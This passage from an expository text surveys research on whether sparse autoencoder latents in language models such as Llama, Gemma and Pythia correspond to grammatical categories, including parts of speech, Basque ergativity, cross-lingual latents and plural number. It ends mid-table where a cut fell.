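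Bondielli and colleagues see the benefit of an SAE as breaking the information into parts that researchers can examine separately, and they don't claim that SAEs make better probes. They used 498 latents, about an eighth as many as the 4,096 numbers in the raw activations, but they selected them from 131,072 using UD's labels. Their study therefore shows that one can assemble approximate versions of UD's categories from latents. It doesn't show which categories a linguist would find by starting from the latents or, since they made no interventions, whether Llama uses any of the groups.

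### Starting from 145 textbook phenomena

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked beyond parts of speech to 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from the past tense and relative clauses to metaphor and politeness. For each one, they made 50 sentences that contained the phenomenon and a minimally edited version of each that didn't. "Her eyes shine like stars", for example, became "Her eyes shine". They then searched for matching latents in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

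Their first score combines two probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability that a latent turns on when the phenomenon is added, given that it was off without it. Necessity is the probability that a latent turns off when the phenomenon is removed, given that it was on with it. Suppose the 50 pairs for the passive give these counts for one latent:

| | On in the active version | Off in the active version |
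|---|---|---|
| On in the passive version | 9 | 36 |
| Off in the passive version | 1 | 4 |

The latent was off in 40 active versions and on in 36 of the corresponding passives, so sufficiency is 0.90. It was on in 45 passives and off in 36 of the corresponding actives, so necessity is 0.80. Their harmonic mean, 0.85, is the Feature Representation Confidence (FRC).

The selected latents had a mean FRC of 0.82 for English syntax, 0.75 for English morphology, 0.86 for Chinese syntax and 0.64 for Chinese morphology. These scores are probably too high, because Jing and colleagues chose the best of many thousands of latents using the same sentence pairs they scored them on. A latent can also score highly by responding to a particular word instead of the phenomenon. Changing "Would you please sit down" to "Please sit down" removes some politeness, but it also removes "would", so a latent for that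 word would score very highly. A linguist could add pairs such as "Would you be cold?" and "Are you cold?", which remove "would" without changing the politeness.

The second score, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), measures how far latents affect what the model writes. Jing and colleagues set a latent to 10 to strengthen the phenomenon and to 0 to remove it, and had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent. They compared the success rates with those for random latents from the same layer:

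strengthening effect = (target − control) / (1 − control)

removal effect = (target − control) / target

FIC is the harmonic mean of the two effects, with a penalty if either is negative. For politeness, strengthening succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random latents, which gives an effect of 0.41. Removal succeeded in 44%, compared with 20%, which gives an effect of 0.55. The FIC was 0.47, the highest of the five phenomena in the published results.

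The more grammatical phenomena did much worse. Linking verbs scored 0.23 and the past tense 0.08. Removing the past tense worked in 48% of trials, compared with 44% for random latents, a difference of two outputs in 50 trials. Jing and colleagues' claim that all the phenomena they tested showed clear causal effects seems too strong for the past tense. They suggest that removal has little effect because several latents share the same function. When they changed up to four latents at once for politeness and for simile, the effect barely grew relative to the controls.

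The method cannot discover new categories because it only searches for latents that match the 145 phenomena on its list. The list is still useful for checking other discoveries, since it includes cleft sentences, tag questions and many other phenomena that have no label of their own in UD. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar latent could test it on these sentence pairs before calling it new.

### Splitting and absorption

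Both studies treat the latents of a particular SAE as given, but its designers chose how many latents it has and how many can be active at once. In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* reports a simple case in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Split latents can still match grammatical categories. If a latent for nouns split into one for singular nouns and one for plural nouns, a linguist would recognise both and could combine them to recover the full class of nouns.

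Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves arbitrary gaps. The same paper describes a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. Another latent, active on forms of "short", activated instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction that a probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the first latent was on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction. Switching off the second latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but made little difference once the "S" component had been removed from its direction.

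This might explain the 81 latents for adjectives. Frequent adjectives could have their own latents, each with a component for "adjective", while a general latent covers the rest. Bondielli and colleagues' counts don't show whether the 81 latents share such a component or are unrelated latents for individual words, but the similarity test could. One would train a probe for adjectives on the raw activations and check whether the word-specific latents share its direction. If they do, the model has a general category that the dictionary has split.

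*A is for Absorption* found the effect in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer active latents. None of them matched an ordinary linear probe at identifying first letters. The latents for first letters tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active, and low precision and high recall when many were. If grammatical latents behave the same way, the same model could appear to split a category or merge it with others, depending on this training setting.

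### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that making a dictionary larger is not enough to ensure it contains the model's true features. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are complete by training SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2 Small, from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserting latents from one SAE into another. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the SAE with 768. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Adding such latents to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed some information altogether. One of the new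 latents responded to the phrase "make sure".

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be divided by training a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary. This "meta-SAE" represents each latent as a sum of about four more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the directions. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

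Many grammatical categories combine, as person and number do in English pronouns. A dictionary could describe these pronouns with three latents for person and two for number, with two active for each pronoun. A larger dictionary could have six latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Sparsity favours the larger set, but linguists need both descriptions, because the "-s" in "walks" depends on both person and number, while the choice between "this" and "these" depends on number alone. A latent for third person singular therefore wouldn't show that the model lacks a general category of number.

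Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few indivisible features. Under that assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that a dictionary of size m finds any feature that satisfies

p ≥ C × T

where p is how often the feature is active, T is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary has a smaller T, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones. Many grammatical categories are very common, and on this theory they should be among the first that a dictionary finds.

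Peng and colleagues tested the theory on dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. Around 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. They also found that splitting can reverse. The latent for texts starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. This pattern disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that a limit on active latents caused the splitting.

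These results weaken the view that features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, but they may not apply to word classes. Peng and colleagues used two text-embedding models, which produce one list of numbers for a whole text. A separate record of which word is the subject would be of little use in such a model. The paper's features included food, jazz and John Coltrane, and the hierarchies it tested were spelling, geography and biological species.

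### The same dictionary trained twice

An SAE's latents could depend on its random initialization, even when nothing else changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order with different seeds. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

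Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had the same base model and dictionary size as those in Bondielli and colleagues' study, but they were trained on the output of a feedforward layer rather than the residual stream, so the exact figure may not carry over. The figure still makes it risky to attach much meaning to latent 86665 or any other single latent from one training run.

Some of Paulo and Belrose's examples involve grammatical categories. A latent for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", appeared in both of the SAEs they compared on a smaller model, with a similarity of 0.97. Another latent, described as responding to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, had no real counterpart. Its assigned partner responded to punctuation and short linking words, and their similarity was 0.27. The description of the legal latent still predicted its activity well, with a score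 of 0.91, so a latent with a clear description in one SAE can be missing from another.

Several later papers report a much higher share of reproducible latents, but *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports by far the lowest figures. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This is the average correlation between matched latents, not the share of latents that reappeared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied k, the number of latents active on each token. All the studies in the table used a similarity threshold of 0.7.

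| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | Share that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75%, averaged over 95 other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64%, in both of two other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3%, in both of two other runs |
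| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several, including Gemma 3 and Llama | 8 times the model's width | 1.1–3.9% |

The rule for matching latents doesn't explain most of this range. Gerasimov and colleagues compared one-to-one pairing with taking the nearest latent, and the two rules selected nearly identical sets. Dictionary size and k matter more. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when either was larger, and more after longer training.

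Whether an SAE's latents are repeatable also depends on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of latents had a close match in the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so an SAE can learn to reproduce a model's activations with less data than it needs for repeatable latents.

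Grammatical latents may be among the more stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents that reappeared in at least 95% of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%. Descriptions of the stable latents more often mentioned phrases, syntactic roles and constructions, while descriptions of the unstable ones more often mentioned spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The word "phrase" occurred in 32.0% of descriptions for stable latents and 4.1% for unstable ones, while "substring" occurred in 11.3% and 38.9% respectively. Removing the stable latents also harmed the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and a "phrase" can be a fixed expression such as "make sure", so these figures only roughly indicate how grammatical the latents are.

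Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues used six measurements on a single SAE to predict which latents would reappear in others. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The matched latents were also active on largely the same tokens, so the result wasn't just due to crowded latents having more neighbours to match. A researcher could use this method to check whether the 498 latents for parts of speech are likely to reappear, without training another SAE, though it has only been tested on small models.

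A latent that reappears in every run isn't necessarily a grammatical category, since it could be a latent for the word "of". The information in a latent may also be present in a run where that latent doesn't reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same subspace, which is the set of all directions that can be made by combining them. Two runs may cover the same plane with different axes. If adjectives work like this, two SAEs could have quite different latents for them and still represent the same distinctions, and a linguist would have to compare whole groups of latents instead of matching individual ones.

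## Grammatical features shared across languages

Most of the latents described so far came from English text. In a model trained on several languages, a single latent might be active on plural nouns in English, French and Turkish. This might be evidence that the three languages have the same plural category, though linguists disagree about whether two languages can ever have the same category.

### Descriptive categories and comparative concepts

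Martin Haspelmath, a linguist who compares languages, argues in *Pre-established categories don't exist* (2007) that every language has its own categories. He points out that linguists describing new languages keep finding categories that fit no existing list. Godoberi, a language of the Caucasus, has a special case for the person who experiences something, but only a handful of verbs use it. Japanese has two classes of adjective-like words, one slightly more like verbs and the other slightly more like nouns. Linguists have long debated whether a certain phrase in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, is a subject or a topic. Haspelmath considers such debates pointless, because the tests for a category differ from language to language and no principle determines which ones count.

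If languages share no categories, typologists need something else to compare. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, therefore separates descriptive categories, which belong to one language, from comparative concepts, which typologists define for comparison. His definition of a dative case, slightly simplified, is a marker for the recipient of verbs such as "give", provided that the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both fit. The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of eastern Russia, doesn't fit despite its name, because it marks a person who is made to do something, not a recipient.

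With this definition, typologists can test the claim that dative markers are always at least as long as accusative ones without deciding whether the Russian and Finnish cases are "the same". Haspelmath thinks they aren't, since each has many uses that the definition doesn't cover. He holds that comparative concepts can be more or less useful but not true or false, and that speakers don't need them.

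Frederick Newmeyer took the opposite view in *Linguistic typology requires crosslinguistic formal categories* (2007). He argued that meaning alone is not enough for comparison, because typologists also make claims about form. A claim about future tenses, for example, is not meant to cover the word "tomorrow". Haspelmath accepted this part of the argument. In 2007 he had wanted to compare grammars by meaning, but his 2010 definitions also include formal terms such as "marker" and "clause". He still denied that languages share the categories themselves, and Newmeyer replied in *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories* (2010).

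If languages take their categories from a common stock, that would explain why Russian and Korean both have something like a dative. Haspelmath's explanation is instead that people everywhere have similar needs, such as referring to things and saying what happened to them, and that languages meet these needs in similar ways.

Haspelmath counts Croft as an ally, but Croft goes further by letting each construction define its own category, even within one language. On his view, languages share the functions that their constructions serve. In *Linguistic Typology Meets Universal Dependencies*, Croft, Nordquist and colleagues propose revising UD so that its relations depend mainly on universal types of construction, and less on the strategies that particular languages use to express them. *Constructions and Strategies in Universal Dependencies* (Nivre, 2025) discusses how to check whether UD can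 represent the constructions in Croft's recent survey of the world's languages.

### "Subject" in Basque

Grammatical subjects show how much these positions differ in practice. Typologists distinguish three roles. In "the lawyer chased the dog", the lawyer is A and the dog is O. In "the lawyer laughed", which has no object, the lawyer is S. English pronouns have one form for A and S ("she chased", "she laughed") and another for O ("chased her"), while Basque groups the roles differently.

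| Role of "the man" | Basque sentence | Meaning | Form of "the man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Gizona etorri da | The man has come | gizona |
| A | Gizonak mutila ikusi du | The man has seen the boy | gizonak |
| O | Mutilak gizona ikusi du | The boy has seen the man | gizona |

The ending "-k" marks A, while S and O have the same form. Linguists call this system ergative and the English one accusative. The way a language groups the three roles is its alignment.

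It is hard to say which of these nouns are subjects in Basque. Case marking groups the man who comes (S) with the man someone sees (O). But in the Basque for "the man wants to come" and "the man wants to see the boy", the unexpressed participants are the one who comes (S) and the one who sees (A), so here Basque groups S with A, as English does. Dyirbal, an Australian language, differs more from English. Its equivalent of "father returned and mother saw" means that mother saw father, so Dyirbal groups S with O even when two clauses are joined.

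Haspelmath would describe Basque with its own Ergative and Absolutive cases, and would use A, S and O only to compare it with other languages. A linguist who believes in shared categories could answer that Basque has the same subjects as English but marks them unusually. For Croft, the case endings and the construction with "want" define two different categories, and neither is more truly the subject than the other.

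UD gives A and S the same relation, nsubj, in Basque as in English, which amounts to adopting one of these answers. A study that uses UD labels to identify grammatical subjects therefore starts with the English grouping, whatever the model's activations look like.

### Shared latents in Llama and Aya

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for latents that respond to number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for these 23 languages. For each model, they trained an SAE on activations from layer 16, halfway through the network. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, eight for every dimension of the activations.

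To find the relevant latents, they first trained a separate probe for each label and language, such as plural in French. The probe had to detect whether a sentence contained a word with that label, using the sum of the activations for all its tokens. They then estimated how much each latent influenced the probe's score:

effect ≈ slope × (new value − old value)

The slope is how fast the score changes with the latent's value. If the slope is 0.5 and the latent goes from 3 to 0, the score falls by 1.5. For each probe, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 latents with the largest effects and called a latent multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. The table gives their main figures.

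| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap between languages for the same property | up to 50% |
| Languages with gender where latent 22860 was among the most influential | 15 of 15 |
| Average overlap between different values, such as plural and past | 13.9% |
| Overlap between singular and masculine | 40.6% |
| Probe accuracy in Llama after removing all multilingual latents | 61% |
| Probe accuracy in Llama after removing only the most multilingual quarter | 64% |

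Overlap between two languages is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 32 that share 21 latents overlap by 49%, so an overlap of 50% means that the two languages share about two thirds of each list. Grammatical number, which many of the languages mark, had more overlap than rarer properties. The results for Llama and Aya were similar, with a few exceptions such as negation, so a model can develop shared latents even when nearly all its training text is in one language.

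The overlap between singular and masculine complicates the result for latent 22860. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the overlap to the many words that mark both properties at once, such as French "il". But then a latent could matter to the gender probes of all 15 languages because it responds to singular pronouns rather than to gender. Haspelmath argues that calling a Spanish form "progressive" adds nothing to the description of how speakers use it. Similarly, calling latent 22860 "gender" adds nothing to a description of what it responds to. Finding that out would require listing the words that activate it in each language.

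### What the removal of latents shows

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the accuracies of 61% and 64% as near chance. The 64% result is more impressive because the most multilingual quarter of the latents accounts for nearly the whole drop in accuracy. Latents in that quarter matter in many languages, whereas a latent counts as multilingual even if it matters in only two, which could be close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese.

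Both figures, however, describe the probes rather than Llama's output. The probes read the same layer as the SAE, so removing a latent changes their scores directly, without involving the rest of the model. A fixed probe can also fail because the removal shifts all its scores in one direction, even if the activations still contain the information. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by training new probes after each deletion.

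The SAEs' mostly English training text may also have favoured shared latents. To test the SAEs on other languages, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well Llama still predicted text. On a scale where 100% means no loss and 0% is as bad as setting the activations to zero, the score was 93% for English and French, 85% for Turkish and 81% for Chinese. A distinction that exists in Turkish but not in English had little chance of getting its own latent. The study also excluded properties annotated in fewer than six of the treebanks, which rules out categories like the Godoberi case for experiencers. It therefore measures sharing only among properties that many of the languages have, not across each language's whole grammar.

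### Changing a translation

The translation experiment gives better evidence that the models use these latents. Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one latent at a multiple of its highest normal value. They chose one latent each for number, tense and gender by looking at which words activated it. They then fed the finished translation back into the model without intervention and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from feminine to masculine. They used 64 sentences for each setting.

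Changing a single latent often changed the translation in the intended way, though for some properties it often failed to. The outputs of probes for other properties rarely changed, which suggests that the interventions were precise. However, this measure can overstate precision, because an intervention that does nothing also leaves those outputs unchanged.

The sentences for gender limit what the experiment can show about grammar. They contain names of people, such as "When Sarah was at the park" in English, "Charlotte a accepté, parce" in French and "Hannah lachte, weil" in German, and the model has to continue with "she", "qu'elle" or "sie". A latent that represents the sex of the person would pass this test in every language. But grammatical gender mostly involves nouns that don't refer to people, and their gender can differ between languages. The word for "spoon" is feminine in French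 ("la cuillère") and masculine in German ("der Löffel"). If the latent distinguished these two words, it would be tracking the gender each language assigns to a noun.

The interventions sometimes failed or produced degenerate text on ordinary sentences from a translation benchmark. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the strength for each property and language, so a shared latent did not work exactly the same way in every case. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model generated.

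### Labels made for comparison

The labels in this study came from UD 2.1, expressed in the terms of UniMorph, another project that annotates word forms across languages. UniMorph's designers gave its labels a status close to that of Haspelmath's comparative concepts, so linguists had already matched the French Plural with the Turkish Plural before the experiment began. Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the models process the two with the same latents.

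Whether languages appear to share a category can depend on how the category is defined. Guaraní, spoken in Paraguay, has noun endings with meanings like "former", as in "my former house". Rachel Nordlinger and Louisa Sadler counted these endings as tense under a broad definition, while Judith Tonhauser excluded them under a narrower one. Haspelmath sees these as two comparative concepts with the same name, not a factual disagreement. A probe for "past" would be trained on different words under each definition and might then rely on different latents.

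Even with an agreed definition, annotators apply labels differently. *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (2018) gives the example of "refrescante" ("refreshing"), which has the same form for masculine and feminine in both languages being compared. Only the Portuguese annotators marked it as masculine, because it modifies a masculine noun. UD also labels "chased" as past in "the dog will be chased" because it is a past participle, although the sentence is about the future. Some of the differences between languages in Brinkmann and colleagues' results may therefore come from the annotation.

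### Which side the result supports

Haspelmath never denied that categories in different languages resemble each other, and wrote in 2007 that "similarities do not imply identity". An overlap of up to 50% is compatible with his view. It also fits Newmeyer's, because two languages could share a category and still differ in the words and endings that express it. An experiment to distinguish the two views would need cases where form and meaning do not match.

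Turkish nouns normally take no plural ending after a numeral. "Books" is "kitaplar", but "three books" is "üç kitap", literally "three book". If a plural latent is active on "kitap" in this phrase, it is responding to the meaning "more than one", and Haspelmath's comparison by meaning can account for it. If it is active on "kitaplar" and on "books" in "three books" but not on "kitap" in "üç kitap", it follows the plural form in both languages rather than the meaning. That would be better evidence for a shared formal category.

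Training also creates a connection between a model's languages that doesn't exist among speakers. Haspelmath argues that one language's categories have no causal link to another's, apart from contact or common descent. In Llama, the same parameters process every language, and reusing a latent for Turkish plurals takes less capacity than learning a new one. Someone who speaks only Turkish has no reason to make their categories compatible with English. Shared latents are therefore better evidence about how one system can learn many languages than about whether Turkish and English have the same plural.

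Joint training doesn't guarantee shared features, though. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dhar and Bisazza in which adding text in a related language didn't always improve the target-language grammar of recurrent networks, an older type of language model. They also cite evidence that models trained mainly on English represent concepts in a way closer to English than to other languages. A latent shared by 15 languages could therefore be an English category that the model extends to the other 14.

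Comparing models that were each trained on a single language would avoid the problem of shared parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues mention one such comparison, by Ruzzetti and others in 2023, which found that models of typologically similar languages were more alike. Joint training can't explain this similarity, but the comparison was between whole models, so it doesn't show which grammatical categories they share.

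### Alignment in multilingual BERT

The meanings of number and tense translate fairly well across languages, but subjects are harder to compare, as Basque shows. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) studied subjects in mBERT, the model behind Chi and colleagues' map of relations. It trained small classifiers to tell transitive subjects (A) from transitive objects (O), using 1,012 nouns of each kind per language, and then applied them to intransitive subjects (S), which were not in the training data. Every language has to distinguish A from O somehow, so the training examples don't show how a language treats S. mBERT's activations for a language resemble an accusative system if the classifier labels S as A, and an ergative one if it labels S as O.

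In the best layers, the classifiers distinguished A from O with over 90% accuracy for most of the 24 languages studied. They usually labelled S as A, even in Basque, but less often there than in the accusative languages. They also did so less often in Hindi and Urdu, which mark A with an ergative ending only in some tenses. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that mBERT's activations reflect each language's alignment, but are biased towards the accusative system because most of the model's training languages are accusative.

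In Basque itself there is a simpler explanation. A classifier could learn that nouns ending in "-k" are A and all others are O. It would then label S nouns as O because they lack "-k", even if mBERT represented nothing as abstract as alignment.

Testing the classifiers on other languages makes this explanation less likely. Classifiers trained on one language distinguished A from O in another with an average accuracy of 82.61%. Those trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were also more likely than the others to label S as O in languages that have no such endings. The effect was modest (an estimate of 0.11, p < 0.05) and depends on only two independent cases, because Hindi and Urdu have almost the same grammar. Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also had low scores for S, possibly because some of their subjects and objects take the same case.

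The high accuracy across languages doesn't necessarily mean that mBERT has a shared category of subject. In transitive sentences, A is more often a person or an animal than O is, and a classifier could use this difference in any language. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that being animate raised a noun's probability of an A label by 16%, after controlling for its actual role. Nominative or ergative case raised it by 15%.

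Passive sentences separate grammar from meaning more clearly. In "she was chased by the dog", "she" is the subject by every test of English grammar, including its form and verb agreement, but the dog does the chasing. The classifiers had no clear preference between A (transitive subject) and O (transitive object) for such nouns, even in layers where they separated ordinary subjects from objects well. The category they detected is therefore not what English grammars call Subject, and seems closer to a mixture of subject, agent and animate noun.

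Papadimitriou and colleagues connect this to the view of Croft and other typologists that being a subject is a matter of degree. Haspelmath, however, repeats the typologist Matthew Dryer's observation that subjects within a single language usually have clear boundaries, and that linguists need graded definitions only when they compare languages. The experiment doesn't show which view is right. Its training examples contained no passives, so grammatical subjects and agents nearly always coincided, and the classifiers didn't have to distinguish them. mBERT might have another direction that separates English Subjects from non-subjects quite sharply. Researchers could look for it by training classifiers on both active and passive sentences, then test those classifiers on Basque to see whether the direction also exists in a language where case endings group the nouns differently.

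## Grammatical number and agreement

Brinkmann and colleagues found that languages share latents for number more than for rarer properties, but linguists disagree about how even a single language represents number. Some think singular and plural are values of equal standing, while others think a grammar marks only the plural. Linguists also disagree about whether one rule or several produce the plural forms "these" in "these dogs", "bark" in "the dogs bark" and "themselves" in "the dogs hurt themselves".

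### One marked value or two

A binary feature has two values, such as [+plural] for "dogs" and [−plural] for "dog". A privative feature is either present or absent, so "dogs" has [plural] and "dog" has no number feature. The privative analysis builds on markedness, an idea linguists in Prague developed in the 1930s. In many pairs of forms, the marked member has something extra, such as an ending, and the unmarked member is also used where the distinction doesn't apply.

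In English nouns, the plural is the marked form. "Dogs" adds an ending to "dog", and the singular is used where there is nothing to count, as with "was" in "That they left early was a surprise", where the subject is a clause and has no number. In English verbs, the singular has the ending, as in "barks". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) points out that the so-called plural form, "bark", also goes with "I" and "you". Endings alone therefore can't show which number is marked in English as a whole.

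Andrew Nevins argues in *Multiple agree with clitics* (2011) that number is privative and person is binary. His evidence is omnivorous number, where one plural marker on the verb can refer to either the subject or the object. The Georgian verb "gxedavt" can mean "I see you all" or "we see you", because the ending "-t" can mark either the subject or the object as plural. According to *On the privativity of number and the possibility of negative feature specifications*, nobody has described a language in which singular agreement works this way. That gap makes sense if singulars have no number feature for the verb to agree with. Nevins's contrast with person is less secure, since *Omnivorous Person, Number and Gender in Mundari* describes omnivorous person agreement in Mundari, a language of eastern India.

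The main counterexample is Kiowa, a language of Oklahoma in which the same ending makes some nouns plural and others singular. In *Valence and Atomic Number*, Harbour analyses Kiowa and its relatives with three binary features, and argues that privative analyses of the same facts need features with no basis in meaning.

A default singular doesn't show whether singular is a value of its own or only the absence of plural. A binary grammar can have a rule that supplies [−plural] wherever nothing else determines the number, so it too produces "was" when the subject is a clause. The same problem arises inside a language model. If one direction represents number, placing singular at 0 and plural at 2 is equivalent to placing them at −1 and 1, because the two differ only by a constant. A separate component for singular would be more informative, as would the model's behaviour when it has no information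 about number.

### Plural latents in three models

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for grammatical number in Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on the embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens start with, and on the output of each attention component and each MLP, which works on one token at a time. Their test phrases came in pairs, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", and the next word was usually the main verb.

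To find latents that respond to number, they used Cliff's delta, which compares every plural value of a latent with every singular one:

δ = P(plural > singular) − P(singular > plural)

Suppose a latent has the values 5, 4 and 1 on three plural nouns and 2, 0 and 0 on three singular ones. The plural noun has the higher value in eight of the nine plural-singular pairs and the lower value in one, so δ is (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.78. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept latents with a δ above 0.7 or below −0.7.

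They then measured how each latent affected the choice of verb. Comparing only "is" with "are" would mix up number with the present progressive ("is running"), so they used 367 verbs that have a single token for each form. Slightly simplified, their measure is

B = Σ w(v) × ln [P(singular form of v) / P(plural form of v)]

The weight w(v) is smaller for verbs that are unlikely in the sentence, because Pythia's relative probabilities for very improbable words are mostly noise. Further terms penalise changes that make verbs in general more or less likely.

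Testing a latent meant giving it the value it had in the other sentence of the pair. If B is 1.5 for the singular sentence and −1.5 for the plural one, the gap between them is 3 points. If the latent's singular value raises the plural sentence's B to 0.6, that covers 2.1 of the 3 points, so the latent's singularising strength is 0.7. Pluralising strength is calculated the same way in the other direction.

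Most of the sentence sets yielded latents for plural nouns but none for singular nouns. Only the longest sentences, with 11 tokens, yielded some latents that were more active on singular nouns. In the embeddings of Pythia, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, 14 of the 15 latents with a strength of at least 0.2 were for plural nouns. The table shows the strongest latent in each model for sentences like "The man that the dog sees".

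| Model | Singularising strength | Pluralising strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that all three models represent number with a privative plural and a default singular. They also found that Pythia's three plural latents differ in meaning: one responds mainly to words for people, one to words for concrete objects such as "lamps" and "buckets", and one to words about art, learning and religion. Some languages have plural markers with similar restrictions, such as Chinese "-men", which is used mostly for people. English has no such rule, and all three latents make plural verbs more likely, so they belong to a single category for agreement.

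For verbs, by contrast, the matrix that turns Pythia's final activations into word probabilities has one latent that makes singular forms more likely and another that makes plural forms more likely. The singular latent is active by default, and plural subjects affect the verb mainly by suppressing that latent. Between the noun and the verb, two more latents, one for each number, push a third in opposite directions. "Privative" therefore fits Pythia's nouns at most. The contrast between nouns and verbs matches the English endings, which mark plural on "dogs" and singular on "barks".

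### A latent that can change the verb but normally doesn't

Solinsky and Pakhomov tested a latent in Pythia's fifth layer, 4:mlp:961, on sentences like "The man that the dog sees". When they switched it on at the last token, Pythia consistently gave plural verbs a much higher probability than singular ones. The next verb should agree with "man", but the latent's ordinary values in the same sentences followed the number of "dog", the noun inside the relative clause, so Pythia wasn't using the latent to choose the main verb.

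The intervention worked because the latent's direction makes plural verbs more likely, whatever activated the latent. The latent may have a normal use in other contexts. When the verb comes right after its subject, as it would after "The man that the dogs", Pythia uses some latents from the same MLP that it doesn't use when the two are farther apart.

Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore added the requirement that, without any intervention, a latent for plural agreement should take one range of values where a plural verb is right and a non-overlapping range where it is wrong. This would also be a useful check on the latents that Brinkmann and colleagues used to change translations.

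Latents can also cause agreement errors in normal use. Another latent, 4:attn:429, promotes plural verbs when other words separate the subject from its verb. After a plural subject, Pythia copies this latent onto every token of the relative clause, including those where the next verb should be singular. In "The boys that the mother", the latent promotes a plural verb even though the verb's subject is "mother". Removing the latent from the last token increased Pythia's preference for singular verbs. People make similar mistakes, such as "the key to the cabinets are", and make them more often when the intervening noun is plural.

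### Does sparsity hide the singular?

The shortage of singular latents could come from the SAE instead of the model. Suppose 70% of nouns are singular, and the activations for singular and plural nouns lie at equal distances on either side of a midpoint. An SAE could describe them in several ways:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active on a singular noun | Active on a plural noun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
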